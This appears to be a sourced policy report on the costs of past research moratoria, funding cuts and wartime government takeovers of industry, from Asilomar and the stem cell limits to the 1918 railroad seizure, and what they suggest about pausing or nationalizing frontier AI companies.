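The GDPR disrupted businesses even though they had two years to prepare. Few of them used the time well. In a survey that Demirer and colleagues cite, only 10 percent of companies expected to comply by the deadline, and data storage barely changed before it. App developers hardly discussed the law online until early 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* reports that investors in consumer businesses started to pull back before the law applied, but that the overall effects in those two years were much smaller than those that followed.

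Developers had reason to keep an app until the deadline if it earned a little money but not enough to pay for compliance, so a wave of withdrawals at the deadline does not prove that advance notice failed. Nobody knows how much worse the disruption would have been if the EU had applied the law immediately.

The law's vagueness also made the notice less useful. It requires "appropriate technical and organizational measures" without specifying them, and national authorities could interpret it differently, so even a company that started preparing in 2016 could not be sure what those authorities would accept. Notice would have been more useful under the June 2026 directive against Anthropic's models, which set a much clearer condition.

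## Did research recover after moratoria in biology?

A moratorium stops research, whereas the drug law and the GDPR let work continue at a higher cost. Biology has had several moratoria. In 1974 molecular biologists postponed some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. In 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which come from early embryos and can turn into any type of cell in the body. In 2012 flu researchers stopped trying to make the H5N1 bird flu virus more contagious. From 2014 to 2017 the US government withheld money from a wider group of "gain-of-function" studies, which could make certain viruses more contagious or more harmful.

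Recombinant DNA research soon flourished, and American stem cell research was back to roughly its expected pace after six years. It is less clear how much of the virus research returned.

| Halt | What stopped | Length | Exemptions | Condition for ending | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Some types of experiment, voluntarily | About 7 months | All other types | Agreement on safety precautions | No good estimate |
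| Stem cells, 2001–09 | Federal funding for work on new cell lines | 7½ years | Existing lines; private and state money | None | US research 35–40% below expected level, 2001–07 |
| H5N1 flu, 2012–13 | Making the virus spread more easily in mammals, voluntarily | 1 year (planned: 60 days) | None | No clear test | No good estimate |
| Gain-of-function, 2014–17 | US funding for work on flu, SARS and MERS viruses | 3 years 2 months | 10 of 21 projects | A new federal policy | 11 projects stayed on hold |

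### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Soon after scientists learned to combine DNA from different species, some of them feared that bacteria carrying genes for cancer or drug resistance might escape from a laboratory. A group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg called for an international moratorium (Russo, *Reconsidering Asilomar*). In February 1975 about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide how to resume the research. Most were American scientists, but companies and government agencies also sent people, and 16 journalists came (Cobb 2025, *Money and murder*). The meeting led to the safety guidelines that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued in 1976 (Embryo Project Encyclopedia).

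The pause probably set research back only slightly, since few laboratories had taken up the method yet. The biotechnology company Genentech, founded in 1976, had bacteria making human insulin two years later. But legislators and local residents continued to fight over the research in hearings and town meetings for some time after scientists reached agreement at Asilomar.

Many scientists regard Asilomar as a success. According to Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, it is known as a model of self-government in which scientists took responsibility for the risks, won public trust and secured the benefits of the technology. Unusually, they stopped before any accident had happened, and no known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA. That record doesn't prove that the precautions prevented harm, because the experiments may have been fairly safe all along. NIH began to relax the guidelines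 within a few years because the dangers looked smaller than people had feared.

Critics of the Asilomar meeting point out that the organizers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, and that most of the people deciding when to resume wanted to use the technique themselves. There was also already commercial interest in the technique. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how one experiment both raised fears of a public health hazard and encouraged entrepreneurs. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the moratorium.

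Asilomar dealt reasonably well with laboratory accidents, which the participants understood and had their own reasons to avoid. It is much weaker evidence that scientists would restrain themselves over deliberate misuse, or over a risk that fell mostly on other people. The NIH guidelines bound only institutions that received NIH funding, so companies followed them voluntarily.

### The 2001 limits on stem cell funding

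Bush's stem cell policy, announced in August 2001, allowed federal funding for research on existing human embryonic cell lines (populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory), but not for creating or studying new ones. Federal limits did not apply to private, state or local money. The policy allowed the first federal grants for this research, but scientists had expected more generous terms under the rules the Clinton administration had drafted. Mouse cells had contaminated most of the approved lines, which made them a poor basis for treatments.

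The most careful estimate of the effect comes from Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern's *Growing Stem Cells* (2012). They counted how often later papers cited 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells, since scientists normally cite the work they build on. They compared these with 51 early papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. Both fields took off after American breakthroughs in 1998 and seemed about equally promising, but the policy applied only to stem cells, and laboratories could not easily switch between the two fields.

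In each field, the economists compared citations from American authors with citations from authors elsewhere, before and after 2001. This accounts for two other possible causes of a decline in American stem cell citations. A general decline in American science relative to other countries would also show up in RNA interference, and a general loss of interest in stem cells would also reduce citations abroad.

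On this measure, US stem cell research fell 35 to 40 percent below its expected level. The gap was about 51 percent in 2001, 59 percent in 2002–03 and 29 percent in 2004–07. US output was lowest in 2003, at 40 percent of the expected level. By 2007 the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

The pace of research recovered, but total output did not catch up. If expected output had been the same every year, a shortfall of 35 to 40 percent over seven years would equal roughly two and a half years of lost work. Nothing in the figures suggests that American scientists later worked faster than expected to make up for it.

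The richest universities recovered best. Output fell by an average of 33 percent at the top 25 US research universities and 46 percent at other American institutions. The top 25 recovered almost fully after 2003, while the others were still behind at the end of the study. Harvard, for example, set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. State funding had a limited effect because it came late. New Jersey was the first state to fund projects, in December 2005, when the recovery was already under way.

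Foreign partners also helped, because they could offer cell lines and funding that Americans could not get at home. Papers Americans wrote with scientists abroad dropped in 2001 but showed no effect after that, while papers by Americans alone fell more.

The study has important limits. Scientists need six months to a year to publish, so a policy announced in August can't explain most of the fall in 2001. Furman and colleagues attribute it partly to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration paused the review of grant applications. The estimate is also relative to other countries, and Britain, Israel and several Asian countries were increasing their support for the field. If they did so partly because the United States had held back, the gap overstates the fall in American research. Some researchers may also have moved to adult or animal stem cells. When the economists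 used those fields as the comparison, a clear American shortfall appeared only in 2002–03.

Citations also don't measure the cost of working around the limits. Laboratories had to keep privately funded work physically separate from federally funded work, which could mean new staff, equipment and supplies. The neuroscientist Fred Gage told *The Scientist* ("Bush and Science at Loggerheads") that he was limiting his effort in the field because of the time and resources it took. A university that built a second laboratory could publish as much as before but had paid twice for the same kind of equipment.

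The stem cell limits were a compromise over the destruction of human embryos, not a safety measure, and they didn't stop anyone from destroying embryos with private money. The harm they did to research helps show how scientists respond to restrictions, but the limits didn't reduce any risk that would offset it.

### The two pauses in virus research

In 2011 two laboratories altered H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study how flu spreads among people. The natural virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. In January 2012, 39 researchers, including scientists from both laboratories, announced a 60-day pause (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). They agreed not to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals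 or experiment with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets.

The group wanted time to find solutions but set no test for when to restart. After about ten months, three leading researchers argued that some countries had met the conditions for resuming, and the group ended the pause in January 2013. A month later, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued seven criteria for funding such work. One required that the new virus could also arise through natural evolution. Otherwise, scientists might create a threat that would never have existed without them. Epstein considers this criterion the most important and criticizes the government for leaving the principle out of its 2024 policy.

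The findings became public despite the pause. A government advisory board first wanted the journals to remove sensitive details from the two papers, but in March 2012 it voted for full publication of revised versions. The main safety gain was the funding rules.

The 2014 pause followed accidents at government laboratories, which had shipped live anthrax bacteria by mistake and contaminated a milder flu virus with H5N1. None of the accidents involved experiments to enhance a virus. On October 17 the government stopped new funding for research likely to make flu viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The Department of Health and Human Services also stopped contract work already under way, but it asked scientists with grants to pause voluntarily.

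Agency heads could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The government paused 21 projects, and 10 of them eventually received funding through exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Of the other 11, eight were on flu and three were on MERS, as Science Trends' *U.S. Has Lifted A 3-Year Long Ban On Creating Deadly Viruses* reports.

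The pause was to last until the government adopted a new policy, which took more than three years. The advisory board delivered its recommendations after 19 months. Officials took another 19 months to turn them into an HHS policy, which came out in December 2017. Other departments never wrote their own policies, so the pause technically continued for them.

Few of the frozen projects seem to have restarted in their old form. Only two went through the new review, and HHS approved both after changes. Some of the other nine may have fallen outside the new definition or continued in a safer form, and some probably ended. The virologist Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led one of the H5N1 studies, warned that continued pauses would slow improvements in vaccines and antiviral drugs (NPR, 2014). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch thought such experiments had "done almost nothing to improve our preparedness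 for pandemic". If he is right, the delay did almost no harm, however many projects ended.

There is also little evidence that the new policy improved safety. Francis Collins, then NIH director, said it was not a particularly significant change. Lipsitch called it a small step forward but wanted the restrictions to cover privately funded work too. HHS reviewed only four projects in the seven years after the policy took effect, which surprised people who had helped write it. In a survey of biosafety professionals that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 responses indicated that the respondent's institution did research that might create enhanced pandemic viruses. Either many of these respondents misunderstood the definition, or the policy missed most of the research it was meant to cover.

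The government has since imposed broader restrictions. In 2025 NIH suspended more than 40 awards as possible "dangerous gain-of-function research", and at least 22 of them concerned tuberculosis, according to the Treatment Action Group, a health advocacy organization. A policy published in July 2026 ends federal funding for such research. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the policy, reports that 40 suspended projects will stay on hold. Critics quoted there point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, worries that the policy's vague wording could make it too lax or too strict. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that microbiologists expect the policy to weaken the response to future outbreaks.

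### How laboratories lose projects and people

A university laboratory pays many of its staff and students from temporary grants. When the money stops, the head of the laboratory usually keeps their job, but technicians and young researchers may have to leave. The laboratory then loses their practical skills and has to hire and train replacements before it can resume the research.

Even a short funding gap can have this effect. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) examines laboratories whose main type of NIH grant was up for renewal between 2005 and 2018. Among those whose grants were renewed, it compares laboratories that got the new money on time with those that waited more than 30 days. More than a fifth of the renewals came late. Because all the laboratories eventually received their money, the comparison isolates the effect of the interruption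 fairly well.

In laboratories with only one such grant, a delay made people 3 percentage points, or about 40 percent, more likely to stop working in the United States. The effect lasted at least five years. The increase was largest among graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, at 6.1 points, while professors showed no effect. About half of the people who stopped working in the United States seem to have left the country, and most of the whole group published less. People who kept working in the country earned 20 percent less than colleagues whose funding had not lapsed.

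Laboratories with several grants lost nobody, presumably because they could pay people from another grant. Delays of more than 90 days also did no more harm than delays of one to three months. The damage seems to begin when a laboratory can no longer promise the next salary, so a promise to resume in six months may keep few people unless someone also pays them in the meantime. Unlike the Gulf rig companies, a laboratory with one grant can't afford to keep its staff while work is stopped.

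The 2025 terminations of NIH grants are a much larger example. *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups* (Oliveira, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that NIH canceled 2,291 active grants, withdrawing $2.45 billion, and froze another 1,534. Oliveira and colleagues expect the terminations to harm early-career researchers most, as they often depend on a single grant.

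Some of the money came back after a federal judge ordered NIH in June 2025 to restore more than 900 grants (Edwards 2025, *NIH Stops Canceling Research Grants Following Court Ruling*). But restoring a grant does not bring back a technician who has taken another job. Jaramillo and Harkness (2026, *Patterns and implications of 2025 NIH-F31 grant terminations*) find that freezes, appeals and reinstatements left doctoral students uncertain for a long time. In a survey of nearly 1,000 researchers by the health news site STAT, more than a quarter of NIH-funded laboratories had laid off staff and 40 percent had canceled planned projects. Two-thirds of the researchers now advised students to look for careers outside academia (Cummings 2026, *Survey*).

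These surveys came soon after the cuts, and researchers who had lost money had more reason to answer. NIH was also slow to award new grants at the time, so the surveys can't separate the effects of the terminations from those of a general shortage of money. Tham and colleagues' study is better evidence on careers, because it followed people for years and had a comparison group.

Some studies cannot resume where they stopped. Science News' *Funding chaos may unravel decades of biomedical research* describes a project in Peru that planned to follow up with 1,000 people treated for tuberculosis to see whether they still had lung damage. During a government shutdown, the researchers could not spend the money set aside for the work. If former patients move away or die during a delay, researchers lose the chance to collect their data, whereas a laboratory can repeat a delayed experiment on bacteria.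 Most AI training runs are more like the bacteria experiment, since a company can save a partly trained model and continue later.

### Why a commercial industry would respond differently

Governments could easily influence these biologists because they funded much of the research. Withholding grants would barely affect a frontier AI company, which is funded by revenue and investors. A government would need a law or a binding order, which would be harder to get around than the limits on federal stem cell funding. Harvard could legally continue its research by replacing federal money with donations. Private funding would not exempt an AI company from a domestic training ban, though the company might try to move the work abroad.

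The voluntary pauses depended on small groups. The 39 flu researchers knew one another's work and needed approval from the same funders and journals, and few would have lost a market by waiting. An AI company that stopped alone could lose customers to its rivals, so it would have more reason to restart early, much as the Soviet Union did in 1961 when it ended the nuclear test moratorium. Recombinant DNA was easier to pause partly because the industry that would depend on it barely existed in 1974.

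An AI pause would also cause different kinds of losses. The biologists had little expensive equipment standing idle, and the lasting damage was to projects and careers. A large AI company would have costly idle hardware but could afford to keep its researchers through a short pause. University AI groups and small start-ups are more like a biology laboratory with one grant. If a broad halt cut off their funding or computing power, they might lose people within weeks, even if the pause was aimed at much larger companies.

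## What did wartime government takeovers of industry cost?

Work usually continues under a government takeover, so the costs come less from idle machines than from new managers, new priorities and uncertainty about who will be in charge next year. During the First World War the United States took operating control of its railroads, telephone and telegraph lines and radio stations, while shareholders still owned most of the property. In the Second World War it left most factories under private management but decided much of what they made. Service mostly continued under the takeovers, and much of what the Treasury spent on them was a transfer rather than a loss to the economy. Forcing factories to change products in the 1940s seems to have done more economic damage.

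### Why the government seized the railroads

By late 1917 war traffic had jammed the eastern railroads. According to Financial History (2024), more than 180,000 loaded freight cars stood at East Coast ports in early November, up from 60,000 in July, while shippers needed more than 148,000 additional empty cars. Many shippers made the shortage worse by hoarding empty cars. Priority tags were supposed to move urgent freight first, but in some regions up to 85 percent of freight had one, according to *The Great Railroad War*, a book review in Railway Age.

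The railroads' wartime committee wanted companies to share cars, locomotives and track. Federal law banned such pooling, and the attorney general refused to rule out prosecution. The committee ordered pooling east of Chicago anyway in late November. A week later the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal railroad regulator, told Congress that voluntary measures would never be enough. It said the government could either suspend most of the antitrust laws, so that the companies could act as one, or take possession of the railroads itself. President Woodrow Wilson took possession in the last week of December, under a 1916 law that allowed it in wartime.

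The fair comparison is therefore between the takeover and what private railroads would have done if they had been legally allowed to cooperate, which might have cleared much of the rail congestion. In *Railroads and Government*, Dixon (1922) doubted that the companies would have cooperated well even if the law had let them.

### How the government ran them and what it paid

Wilson put Treasury Secretary William McAdoo in charge of a new Railroad Administration. The government could not direct two million railroad workers by itself, so McAdoo appointed experienced railroad managers and made them give up their company posts. They sent freight by the fastest route, even when the shipper had asked for another. They pooled cars nationally and let railroads use former rivals' terminals and stretches of track. They cut about 67 million passenger train-miles a year, a little over 10 percent of the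 national total. Passenger travel still grew by 8 percent in 1918, so the remaining trains were more crowded.

In March the U.S. Congress (1918) passed the Federal Control Act, which set the owners' compensation. Each railroad could receive up to its average annual operating income for the three years ending in June 1917. If a railroad had earned $8 million, $12 million and $13 million in those years, the government would pay it up to $11 million a year. The government kept any operating income above the agreed payment and made up any shortfall. It also had to return the property in substantially as good repair as when it took control. An owner who rejected the terms could collect up to 90 percent of the estimated payment while three referees, and if necessary a court, settled the rest.

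The formula was simple, but officials and companies took until late October 1918 to agree on the standard contract, ten months after the seizure and weeks before the armistice. Of the large railroads and terminal companies, 161 signed and 57 did not. Payments for all the railroads came to about $945 million a year.

Dixon, a Princeton economist, thought the bargain was fair to both sides because the three years included a poor year and the most profitable year in railroad history. The Southern Railway refused to sign because it had recently spent heavily on improvements that did not yet show in its earnings. An AI company with fast-growing revenue could make the same complaint much more forcefully. The act did let the president agree on a different amount in such exceptional cases.

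### The railroad deficit

Dixon put the government's out-of-pocket cost at at least $1.85 billion, roughly 2 percent of annual national output at the time. The second row below is that total minus the other two amounts.

| Period | Cost to the government |
|---|---|
| First year of federal control, 1918 | About $200 million |
| January 1919 to February 1920 | About $980 million |
| Six-month income guarantee after the return | $668 million |
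| Total | At least $1.85 billion |

McAdoo's wage increases applied from January 1918, but freight and passenger rates did not rise until around the middle of the year. Dixon attributes the whole first-year deficit to this delay. Costs kept rising in 1919, and officials were reluctant to raise rates again. A coal strike that autumn added to the losses.

Most of the deficit was a transfer from taxpayers to shippers and passengers, who paid less than the service cost. Raising rates sooner would have reduced the deficit but made the country hardly any richer. Walker Hines, who succeeded McAdoo and was defending his own record, claimed that the public had paid less in rates and taxes together than it would have under private control. Dixon, who had less at stake, thought that without federal money most of the railroads would have gone bankrupt or come close to it.

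The clearest transition costs came at the end of federal control. After the armistice, people expected the railroads to go back to their owners, but for months nobody knew when. Officials made no long-term plans in 1919 while they waited for Congress. When the companies regained control on March 1, 1920, they had to retrieve cars from all over the country, and they complained that the government had neglected maintenance. The Treasury then decided that the law allowed only one final payment to each company after the guarantee ended. This tied up about $600 million when the railroads badly needed cash, until Congress changed the law in February 1921. The Railroad Administration went on settling accounts and did not close until 1939, according to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*.

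### Whether federal control improved the service

Hines said unified operation had handled exceptionally heavy traffic in 1919 with little congestion. Shippers, who had paid the higher rates, were among the strongest opponents of continued federal control. Dixon judged the first year a success on the whole and the second unsatisfactory to everyone.

The evidence can't settle the dispute, because the government took every important railroad and left no comparable group in private hands. It released more than 2,000 short lines in mid-1918, but many of these depended on the large railroads for their traffic. The armistice also changed what the railroads had to carry less than eleven months into federal control. Federal control probably relieved the jam, since it removed the legal barrier to pooling, but that is weak evidence that the government managed the railroads better than private companies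 would have with the same freedom.

The war itself caused much of what passengers and shippers disliked. Wages and the price of materials would have risen under private owners too, and troops and munitions would still have needed the track. The takeover added ten months of bargaining over contracts, a year of waiting and the work of separating the companies again. It may also have made labor more expensive. Dixon writes that the government's national agreements on working conditions made it harder for the companies to run efficiently afterward, although the same agreements gave workers an eight-hour day. Nobody seems to have quantified these effects.

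### The telephone and telegraph takeover

The telephone system was in much better shape than the railroads when the government took control of it on July 31, 1918. Janson and Yoo (2013) show in *The Wires Go to War* that Postmaster General Albert Burleson had wanted public ownership since 1913. Burleson told Congress that spies might use the wires and that a telegraph strike could paralyze them. Supporters of the bill authorizing the takeover presented it as a power to hold in reserve. President Wilson signed the bill on July 16 and ordered the takeover six days later.

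The Post Office had no experience of running a telephone network, so Burleson told the companies' managers to carry on as before. From January 1919 a board made up entirely of industry executives ran the system. AT&T, the largest company, kept its dividend of $8 a share, and the government took on the risk of losses. The takeover ended after exactly a year and cost the Treasury just over $13 million. Buying AT&T's Bell System would have cost far more, since its physical property alone was worth about $1.2 billion, according to a document from the time, the Woodrow Wilson Presidential Library's *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems*.

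Burleson raised telephone charges, although customers had expected a government without shareholders to charge less. He introduced a fee of $5 to $15 for each new connection, which he later cut to $3.50. He also raised long-distance rates by 20 percent, and then local rates. The rate increases came to about $50 million. Courts in ten states blocked some of them until the Supreme Court ruled for the government in June 1919.

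Here too, the war explains much of the trouble. Nathan Kingsbury, a vice president of AT&T, testified that wages had risen about 50 percent during the war and that copper had doubled in price by 1917. The government lost money, in his view, because it could not raise rates as fast as costs rose. Officials and company representatives blamed poorer service on wartime shortages and the loss of thousands of workers, many of them to the army. The only effects Kingsbury attributed to government control itself were a small loss of morale and more pressure to raise wages.

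Workers lost bargaining power. Burleson held that nobody could legitimately strike against the government, and in April 1919 telephone operators struck across much of New England. The pay dispute predated the takeover, but the government now acted as the employer. By that summer the unions, the companies and the state regulators all wanted a return to private control.

The most expensive effect of the takeover may have been weaker competition. Burleson considered rival telephone companies wasteful, ordered them to plan mergers and approved 34. AT&T's share of the market had fallen below half by 1907, but its Bell System had 80 percent by 1934. Janson and Yoo argue that Burleson's orders helped to restore the monopoly. AT&T had promised in 1913 to limit its acquisitions, and the orders reversed that policy. But 34 mergers can explain only part of so large a change, most of which may have happened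 after the government returned the wires. Any loss of competition the takeover caused is a lasting cost rather than a transition cost, and the Treasury's $13 million does not include it.

### The Navy's control of radio

President Wilson closed or took over every radio station on April 6, 1917, the day the United States entered the war. The Navy added more than 50 commercial stations to its own network and shut the others. Amateurs had to lower their antennas and seal their equipment. Owners of closed stations could not use them at all, while most telephone customers mainly noticed higher bills.

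The Navy's control also removed a patent obstacle to making better vacuum tubes, which radio equipment needed. Several companies held patents on parts of the tube, so each could block the others from making a good one. The government promised to cover the cost of any infringement claims, which let manufacturers combine the best designs. It could have made the same promise without taking over or closing any stations.

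After the war Congress refused to give the Navy permanent control of radio, but the industry did not return to its old form. The Navy believed that British interests controlled the American Marconi Company, the leading radio firm, and did not want it to regain its position. It asked a lawyer at General Electric to set up a new company, the Radio Corporation of America, with a limit on foreign ownership. American Marconi exchanged its assets for shares in the new company, which then shared patents with General Electric and AT&T. Janson and Yoo describe the result as a monopoly approved by the government.

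### Forced conversion in the Second World War

In the 1940s the government mostly relied on contracts, control of materials and bans on making civilian goods. In February 1942, for example, carmakers had to stop making civilian cars, and they switched to tanks, engines and aircraft. Many historians have described the results as a production miracle, in which factories learned to make each batch of weapons faster and more cheaply than the last.

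The economic historian Alexander Field disagrees. *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (2023) finds that total factor productivity in manufacturing, which is output relative to the labor and capital used, fell by 5.1 percent a year from 1941 to 1945, or almost a fifth in all. It partly recovered after the war but was still about 9 percent lower in 1948 than in 1941. The comparison with 1948 is more convincing because factories made mainly civilian goods in both 1941 and 1948, whereas it is hard to compare the value of a bomber with that of the cars a factory would otherwise have built.

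In *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*, Field mainly blames sudden, radical and temporary changes in what factories made. Companies had to retool their plants, and workers' knowledge of their old products became much less useful. In a passage quoted by Bunk, Field also writes that scarce materials and hoarding left factories idle at times. Some of this cost came from the war rather than the government's orders. By April 1942 Japan had cut off almost all of America's natural rubber, which would have hurt tire makers under any policy.

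*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2024) finds a more favorable result for aircraft plants. Ilzetzki points out that earlier evidence that factories learned from experience was mostly correlational, and the government may have sent more orders to plants that were already improving. To avoid this problem, the study uses changes in military strategy. When the armed forces needed more of one type of aircraft, its makers got more orders whether or not they were efficient.

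Higher demand raised productivity, mainly in plants already close to full capacity. These plants improved their methods, bought more parts from other firms and reduced absenteeism. Plants with spare capacity mostly used more of it. In an early version of the study, Ilzetzki estimated that a 1 percent increase in demand raised productivity by 0.2 percent.

Field and Ilzetzki can both be right because they measure productivity from different starting points. Suppose a car factory produces goods worth 100 in 1941. With the same amount of labor and machinery, it produces only 50 in its first year of making bombers, 80 by 1944, and 91 after it returns to cars at the end of the war. Productivity on the bomber line rose by 60 percent, but the factory never returned to its 1941 level. Field's figures include the initial drop. Ilzetzki compares production lines that were already making aircraft, so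 a loss that hit all of them equally would not appear in the results.

The evidence also comes from different industries. Aircraft makers had huge orders for a product that many of them already knew, while Field's figures cover all of manufacturing, including firms that had to drop their usual products. The low productivity of 1948 suggests that wartime learning was not much use afterward, at least for manufacturing as a whole, though years without normal investment in civilian equipment may also have lowered productivity.

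### Secrecy orders and later invention

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret and withheld their patents. It lifted almost all of the orders when the war ended. Gross (2022) used this episode in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* to study how secrecy affects companies' later inventions.

Companies that received many secrecy orders moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960, 15 years after the war. Some temporarily stopped patenting. Gross explains in a summary that the reaction was strongest among companies that had no part in the government's wartime research. They presumably had less to gain from the government in return for secrecy. Later inventors were also less likely to cite patents that had stayed secret for a long time, which suggests that fewer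 people built on them. While an order was in force, the owner could not sell the invention.

These results don't show how much invention the country lost. A company that left radar for another field may have done equally useful work there, and a company that stopped patenting may have kept inventing and kept its inventions as trade secrets. The study gives stronger evidence of how long the effects last. A few years of secrecy changed what companies worked on for more than a decade, even though the government ended the policy promptly.

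### The nuclear monopoly

The government kept control of nuclear technology after the war. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new federal commission ownership of nearly all material that could fuel a reactor or a bomb, along with the plants that made it. Private companies could not own reactors, though some, such as General Electric and Union Carbide, ran government plants as contractors. The act also restricted most technical information about nuclear energy from the moment anyone produced it, and it banned patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for making their fuel.

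The commission prioritized bombs and the Navy prioritized submarine reactors, so civilian power advanced slowly. A small experimental reactor in Idaho first produced electricity in December 1951. Congress let companies own and run licensed reactors in 1954, but the government continued to own the fuel for another ten years. The first full-scale civilian nuclear power station in the United States opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in December 1957, more than a year after Britain opened Calder Hall.

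The monopoly may not explain this delay, since Britain's program was also state-owned. American utilities had cheap coal and little need for a new source of power. Even after 1954, many companies hesitated until Congress limited their liability for accidents in 1957. The eight-year monopoly may therefore have delayed civilian nuclear power by a few years or hardly at all.

The harm from secrecy was clearer abroad. The 1946 act cut Britain off from American nuclear research, though British scientists had helped build the first atomic bomb. Britain then repeated much of the work and tested its own bomb in 1952.

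The closure stranded little private capital because the civilian nuclear industry did not yet exist in 1946, and there were no private power reactors or customers who depended on them. Closing an established industry for eight years would cause much larger losses, so the nuclear case is a poor guide to the immediate cost of doing so.

### The steel seizure of 1952

Congress had passed a law authorizing each First World War takeover. In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills without authorization from Congress. The companies' executives kept running the mills, and production continued.

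On June 2 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The majority held that the president had no power to seize the mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution. In 1947 Congress had considered allowing seizures to deal with strikes and had decided against it. In an opinion that courts still rely on, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has approved an action, uncertain when Congress has neither approved nor opposed it, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will.

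The workers walked out after the ruling and stayed out for 53 days. The seizure did not cause the strike, which would otherwise have begun in April. But the case shows how a takeover with a weak legal basis can fail. The government and the companies went through a disruptive change of control, reversed it eight weeks later and still had to settle the original dispute.

### Whether emergency powers outlast the emergency

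The economist Robert Higgs argues that a government never fully gives back the power it gains in a crisis. His 1987 book *Crisis and Leviathan* traces much of the growth of the American government to a series of national emergencies, whose legacies lasted long after each crisis had passed, according to its publisher, the Independent Institute. In what Higgs calls the ratchet effect, government expands quickly in an emergency and shrinks afterward, but not to the size it would otherwise have had, partly because people have come to accept its new role. His *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* adds that people inside and outside government use each phase of a crisis to get policies that expand the government's power.

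Several officials wanted the government to keep control of industries it had taken over during the First World War. Burleson wanted to keep the telephones, and Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels wanted to keep radio. McAdoo stunned many people after the armistice by asking for five more years of federal control of the railroads, according to Sunday Magazine's *McAdoo Talks of the Railways*. All three failed. Janson and Yoo conclude that measures justified by an emergency need not last, and that the unpopular telephone takeover ended serious support for public ownership of American telephones.

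The legal time limit only partly explains why federal control of the railroads ended. The Federal Control Act was written as emergency legislation and required the government to return the railroads within 21 months of the peace treaty's ratification. But the Senate had rejected the treaty in November 1919, so the 21 months had not begun when the railroads were returned. Control ended because Wilson set a date and few people with influence wanted it to continue.

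The rules governing the industries did change permanently. The law that returned the railroads in 1920 let the ICC set minimum as well as maximum rates and created a board to settle labor disputes. Dixon notes that reformers had wanted many of the law's provisions for years and that the war's upheaval made them much easier to pass. AT&T kept its connection charge, which Burleson had justified as a war measure. These cases fit a mild version of Higgs's argument, in which owners get their property back but the government keeps some of its new influence.

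Many economists reject the larger theory. Higgs recounts their objections in the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*: emergencies are temporary departures from a trend, and slower forces, such as an aging population or a wider right to vote, explain the growth of government. *Endogenous Ratcheting* (Novak 2025) reports statistical evidence for the ratchet, but it appeared in the *Independent Review*, a journal that Higgs founded, so it is not a neutral test. Data on the overall size of government are also of little help in predicting whether a particular takeover will last.

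The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule makes a different objection. He argues that the pressures of an emergency can lead legislators to give the president too little power as well as too much, with no consistent bias either way. He is answering critics of emergency laws, who say that frightened legislators give too much. His argument does not directly contradict Higgs, because a grant of power could be the right size during a crisis and still last too long. The history of 1917 to 1920 gives Vermeule some support. Congress let the government take the struggling railroads, but it also let Burleson take the telephones, which were not in trouble, and it refused to let the Navy keep the radio stations.

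## What would a government takeover disrupt at AI companies?

America's railroads kept running under government control in 1918 partly because the tracks, trains and most of the managers stayed in place. A government that took over an AI company would get its chips and model weights just as easily, but it could lose researchers, foreign customers and the investors who pay for new data centers. How much it lost would depend on how far the takeover went, and officials can gain a lot of control over a company without owning any of it.

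### From contracts to full ownership

In soft nationalization, the state gains control of AI companies gradually, probably as officials grow more worried about national security. They might first set security rules and require companies to report on new models, then limit who can buy the service, vet employees and eventually take shares. They could stop once they had the control they wanted. This seems more likely than a sudden seizure, partly because some frontier labs are hard to separate from the businesses around them. Google, for example, builds its lab's models into its search engine and sells them through its cloud service.

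A government can have considerable control over companies without owning them, as in the defense industry. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that the US government typically owns no shares in companies such as Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. But it is their main customer, decides who gets a security clearance, restricts what foreigners may learn and places its own employees in their plants to check the work.

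In 2026 Senator Sanders and President Trump both proposed that the government own part of the AI industry. Sanders's bill of June 18 would make AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales hand over half their stock as a one-time tax, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the senator's office, describes a seven-member commission that would vote the shares. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list, and the Senate would confirm them. Sanders also wants the government to have as many seats as the other owners on each company's board, according to Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), an essay that supports his goals but opposes the 50 percent stake.

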